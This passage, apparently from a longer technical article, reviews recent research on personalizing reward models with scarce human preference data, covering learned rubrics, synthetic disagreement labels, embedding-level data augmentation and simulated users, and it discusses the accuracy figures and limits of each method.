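*P-GenRM*, a generative reward model from a team at Alibaba, writes such rules for individual users. From a question and a few of the user's earlier choices, it writes a short description of the user and derives weighted criteria for judging answers to that question. These criteria can express conditional preferences in words. For one user who asked for music recommendations, the model gave creativity and diversity 10 points each out of 100. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, it dropped both and gave 15 points to exploring several viewpoints.

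The researchers varied the number of earlier choices on data from 131 Arena users, whom the benchmark's creators had selected because their preferences were hard to predict and highly personal:

| Earlier choices supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same population, with no information about individuals, reached 67.2% accuracy. A developer with only one or two choices per user would therefore do better to use this shared model for everyone. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern needs at least three choices to show. With standard errors of about two points, the jump at three choices is probably real, but one result beyond three is weak evidence that accuracy has levelled off. On PRISM, the lead over the shared model was smaller, 65.3% to 63.3%.

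A person's past choices help a language model predict their preferences more than demographic details do. On the PRISM dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model without special training was right 52.0% of the time with no information about the user, 53.0% with demographic details, and 56.2% with past choices.

*P-GenRM* also borrows from similar users. It sorts the written descriptions of users into 50 groups, called prototypes. To judge an answer, it can write several sets of criteria for the user, add the criteria of the most similar users in the same group, and combine the resulting scores.

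| Sets of criteria | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the user | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 for the user | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 8 for the user, 4 from similar users | 74.3% | 67.5% |
| 16 for the user, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 for the user, 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding four similar users to eight sets of the user's own criteria raised accuracy by 0.7 points on Arena, which is within the standard error, and by 1.8 points on PRISM. The number of prototypes made little difference. With 25 prototypes instead of 50, accuracy was 73.2% on Arena and 66.3% on PRISM, about the same as with no similar users. Using more than 50 did not improve accuracy further.

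Similar users were poor substitutes for the person on PRISM, where their criteria alone did worse than the shared model. Accuracy also fell when the number of similar users went from 8 to 16. This may be because the scoring formula gives similar users half of the total influence however many there are, so the larger group includes less similar people but has the same combined weight.

### Criteria from seventy comparisons

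Written criteria can also replace a shared reward model. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) learned such criteria from just 70 comparisons. For each comparison, a language model proposes criteria that would explain the human choice. A judge applies them, and if it picks the answer the human rejected, the language model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. A selection step keeps criteria that differ in meaning, and the process stops when new comparisons add little. The result was about 60 criteria under five headings.

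| Judge | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no criteria | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt written by experts | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, learned criteria | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Qwen3-8B, 26 million comparisons | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Best Skywork-Reward-V2 model tested | 86.5% | 90.9% |

With the learned criteria, the judge beat a reward model trained from the same base model on hundreds of thousands of times more comparisons. But the judge had most of its accuracy before it saw any of the 70 comparisons, and on RewardBench 2 a good prompt supplied much of the rest. The best of the trained reward models still scored much higher than the judge. Criteria learned from GPT-4's ratings worked almost as well as criteria learned from human choices (84.4% and 84.6% on average). The human labels evidently contained little that a language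 model couldn't supply, at least for these tests of general quality.

The method can miss an unusual preference. If dose questions make up 1% of the data, 70 random comparisons have a 50% chance of including none, and the process may stop because the common criteria have begun to repeat. A careless click can also lead the method to a criterion that reflects no real preference, since it looks for criteria that explain every label it sees. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that criteria from general conversation may not suit specialized subjects.

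Other trials confirm that criteria need to be specific. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained policies for medicine and science, and found that a fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt, because the list missed what particular prompts required. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) kept adding criteria during training by comparing the policy's new answers, which improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written criteria alone.

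Criteria also need checking. *C2* (2026) found that a reward model became less accurate when it used criteria it had written itself. Training on examples of both helpful and misleading criteria solved this, and let an 8-billion-parameter model match its performance with criteria from a model four times its size. *OpenRubrics* (2025) checks generated criteria against human choices and discards those that don't fit. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with a larger judge, revising criteria until they reproduced the human choice gave 88.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 85.8% for revising them without this check. On RewardBench 2, the check made almost no difference.

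How the criteria are combined also matters. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) turns a user's history into a personal checklist and scores an answer by the share of items it satisfies. On a ten-item checklist, recommending a dangerous dose would lower the score by a tenth, the same as using the wrong formatting.

### Synthetic judgments of disagreement

A language model can also supply missing labels. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used one to estimate how much people would disagree about each pair. They asked Llama 3 to judge the pair ten times and calculated

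margin = |votes for A − 5| / 5.

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote 0.6, and a 5–5 vote 0. The training loss was the usual Bradley–Terry loss with this margin subtracted from the score gap, which pushes the scores further apart when the synthetic votes agree.

The researchers tested the method on 150 pairs by comparing the model's predictions with human guesses of how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts that allowed several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. It rose from 0.47 to 0.66 on the 25 pairs from PRISM but fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on 25 pairs from *WebGPT*. These samples are small, and the human guesses came from three annotators.

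The formula also handles exceptions poorly, because it measures how much the synthetic votes agree with one another but not whether they agree with the human. If a person chooses the detailed answer and all ten synthetic votes go to the brief one, the margin is 1, and training treats the detailed answer as a unanimous favourite. The margin can also distort what the reward model learns from accurate labels. With many human votes split 80–20 and a margin of 0.6, the best score gap is 1.81 instead of 1.39, so the reward model predicts an 86% win rate instead of 80%.

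Asking one model the same question ten times is a poor way to predict annotator disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan et al., 2025) compared this method with asking the model directly what share of annotators would give each label. On contested items, the direct estimates were closer to the human votes in 98% of matched comparisons. Repeated sampling was usually better at predicting the majority's label.

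Ni and colleagues also found that, on contested items, models trained to reason with verifiable rewards predicted the vote better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons, which is discouraging for developers who use reasoning models as judges. They suggest that training on problems with a single right answer may prepare models poorly for questions with several valid ones. Showing the models five labelled examples made their predictions of chatbot preferences worse in every comparison. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

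Some later methods return to human votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses several people's labels for each pair to train reward models that predict an average and a spread. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates how often each annotator gives each kind of wrong label, and adjusts how strongly each pair affects training. But it assumes every pair has one true preference, so an annotator who consistently holds a minority view would look like one who makes mistakes.

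### Extra pairs without extra text

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create extra training pairs without writing new answers. Their method, LENS, starts from the list of numbers a language model uses to represent an answer. A small network compresses the list, adds random noise, and expands the result into a new list. Each new list keeps the label, preferred or rejected, of the answer it came from.

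They started with 1,000 human comparisons from each of two datasets. To test a reward model, they let it pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt, and had a stronger reward model score its picks:

| Training data | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human comparisons | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Expanded eightfold with newly written answers (best method) | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Expanded eightfold with LENS | 2.20 | 1.48 |

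With 100 human comparisons, a fourfold expansion raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. The gain is useful, but the score is still well below the one achieved with 1,000 human comparisons and no expansion. No people judged the results, although 61% of the time GPT-4 preferred a policy trained using LENS to one trained using newly written answers.

LENS could help a reward model learn an exception that regularization keeps it from learning. In the earlier calculation with a penalty on large weights, the model still predicted a 63% chance of choosing the brief answer after ten dose comparisons. If we treat the synthetic pairs as near-copies, expanding the data eightfold lowers that prediction to 33%, and the model gets the exception right. But reducing the penalty to an eighth of its strength would have the same effect and carry the same risk of learning coincidences.

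The method can't create an exception that the human comparisons don't contain. It is also least reliable when the two answers are almost equally good. Tao and colleagues prove that a synthetic pair keeps the original order if the gap between the two answers is large enough relative to the noise and reconstruction errors, but this guarantee doesn't cover pairs with a small gap.

### Simulated people and real ones

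The main objection to borrowing knowledge from language models is that what these models have learned about people may itself be an average. If so, they would fill gaps in the preference data with majority tastes or stereotypes, and the result would look like evidence about the people missing from the data.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned to talk to four unnamed models and rank them. GPT-4o then simulated each participant from their demographic details, stated values and wishes for AI. In one version it ranked the models based on the person's own conversations, and in another it held conversations itself.

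The simulation reproduced the overall popularity of the models almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, although four models are few for a correlation. It was much worse at predicting individuals:

| Method of predicting a person's favourite | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Always guessing the most popular model (calculated from the reported odds) | about 33% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% |
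| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40% |
| The person's own ratings in the same session | 69% |

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it did no better than always predicting the overall favourite, regardless of the participant. The simulation also fell far short of the 69% ceiling, though that ceiling is generous because people gave their ratings and rankings minutes apart and would probably agree with themselves less after a few weeks.

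Some of the errors came from the order in which the models were listed. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as the best 45% of the time and the one listed last only 7%. Real participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. The simulated users also resembled one another much more than real people did, and drifted towards general policy debates such as universal basic income. Only real participants raised some subjects, including abortion and immigration to Britain. A developer who relied on simulated users might therefore never collect comparisons on the subjects where people differ most.

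Written profiles also did poorly when real people judged the answers. Participants chose the first response from a model with their profile in its prompt 17.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the same kind of model without a profile. The rate was 28.5% for a model trained on everyone's PRISM choices and 31.8% for one that also learned parameters for each person. The profiled model's answers were shorter, which explains much of its poor result. Kirk and colleagues also used small models with simple prompts, and they note that more advanced simulators exist.

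Other studies suggest that a profile changes a language model's judgments less than it should. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), four language models labelled 825 utterances, sometimes using personas drawn from two experts' doctoral theses. Switching models changed the labels more than switching personas did. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, concludes that language models' judgments understate how much people disagree.

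Profiles can still improve predictions for the people an average describes worst. *PrivacySIM* (2026) tested how well language models predict users' privacy choices. Without a profile, the models assumed an average user and were least accurate for the people most concerned about privacy. Adding users' attitudes to privacy improved accuracy most for two groups of these people. Those attitudes bear directly on privacy choices, whereas age or nationality might have helped much less.

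The average also depends on which language model supplies it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Given prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same human preferences, and the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on varying amounts of preference data, the difference persisted, and a developer with few human comparisons has even less data to counteract it.

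### Where to spend human labels

Language models can at least help find the pairs that need human attention. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with one another much more on texts that also divide people. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* uses such disagreement to choose which items scarce experts should examine.

But language models can agree with one another and still be wrong about people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether an argument would change someone's mind, and their judgments matched one another's much better than they matched people's. A developer therefore needs human votes on some pairs where the models agree. If the models are wrong about 5% of these pairs, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the errors, but recognizing it would take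 several people's votes on each pair.

Kirk and colleagues advise anyone who simulates users to randomize the order of the options, introduce current news topics, and calibrate the simulated users' style against real conversations. For the health chatbot, the developer could also ask a language model to list situations in which people might want more detail than usual, such as questions about doses, drug interactions or symptoms in infants. Ten human comparisons for each situation would show whether the preference really reverses there. Simulated users can't replace repeated questions to real people, though, because their consistency reflects only the language model's.
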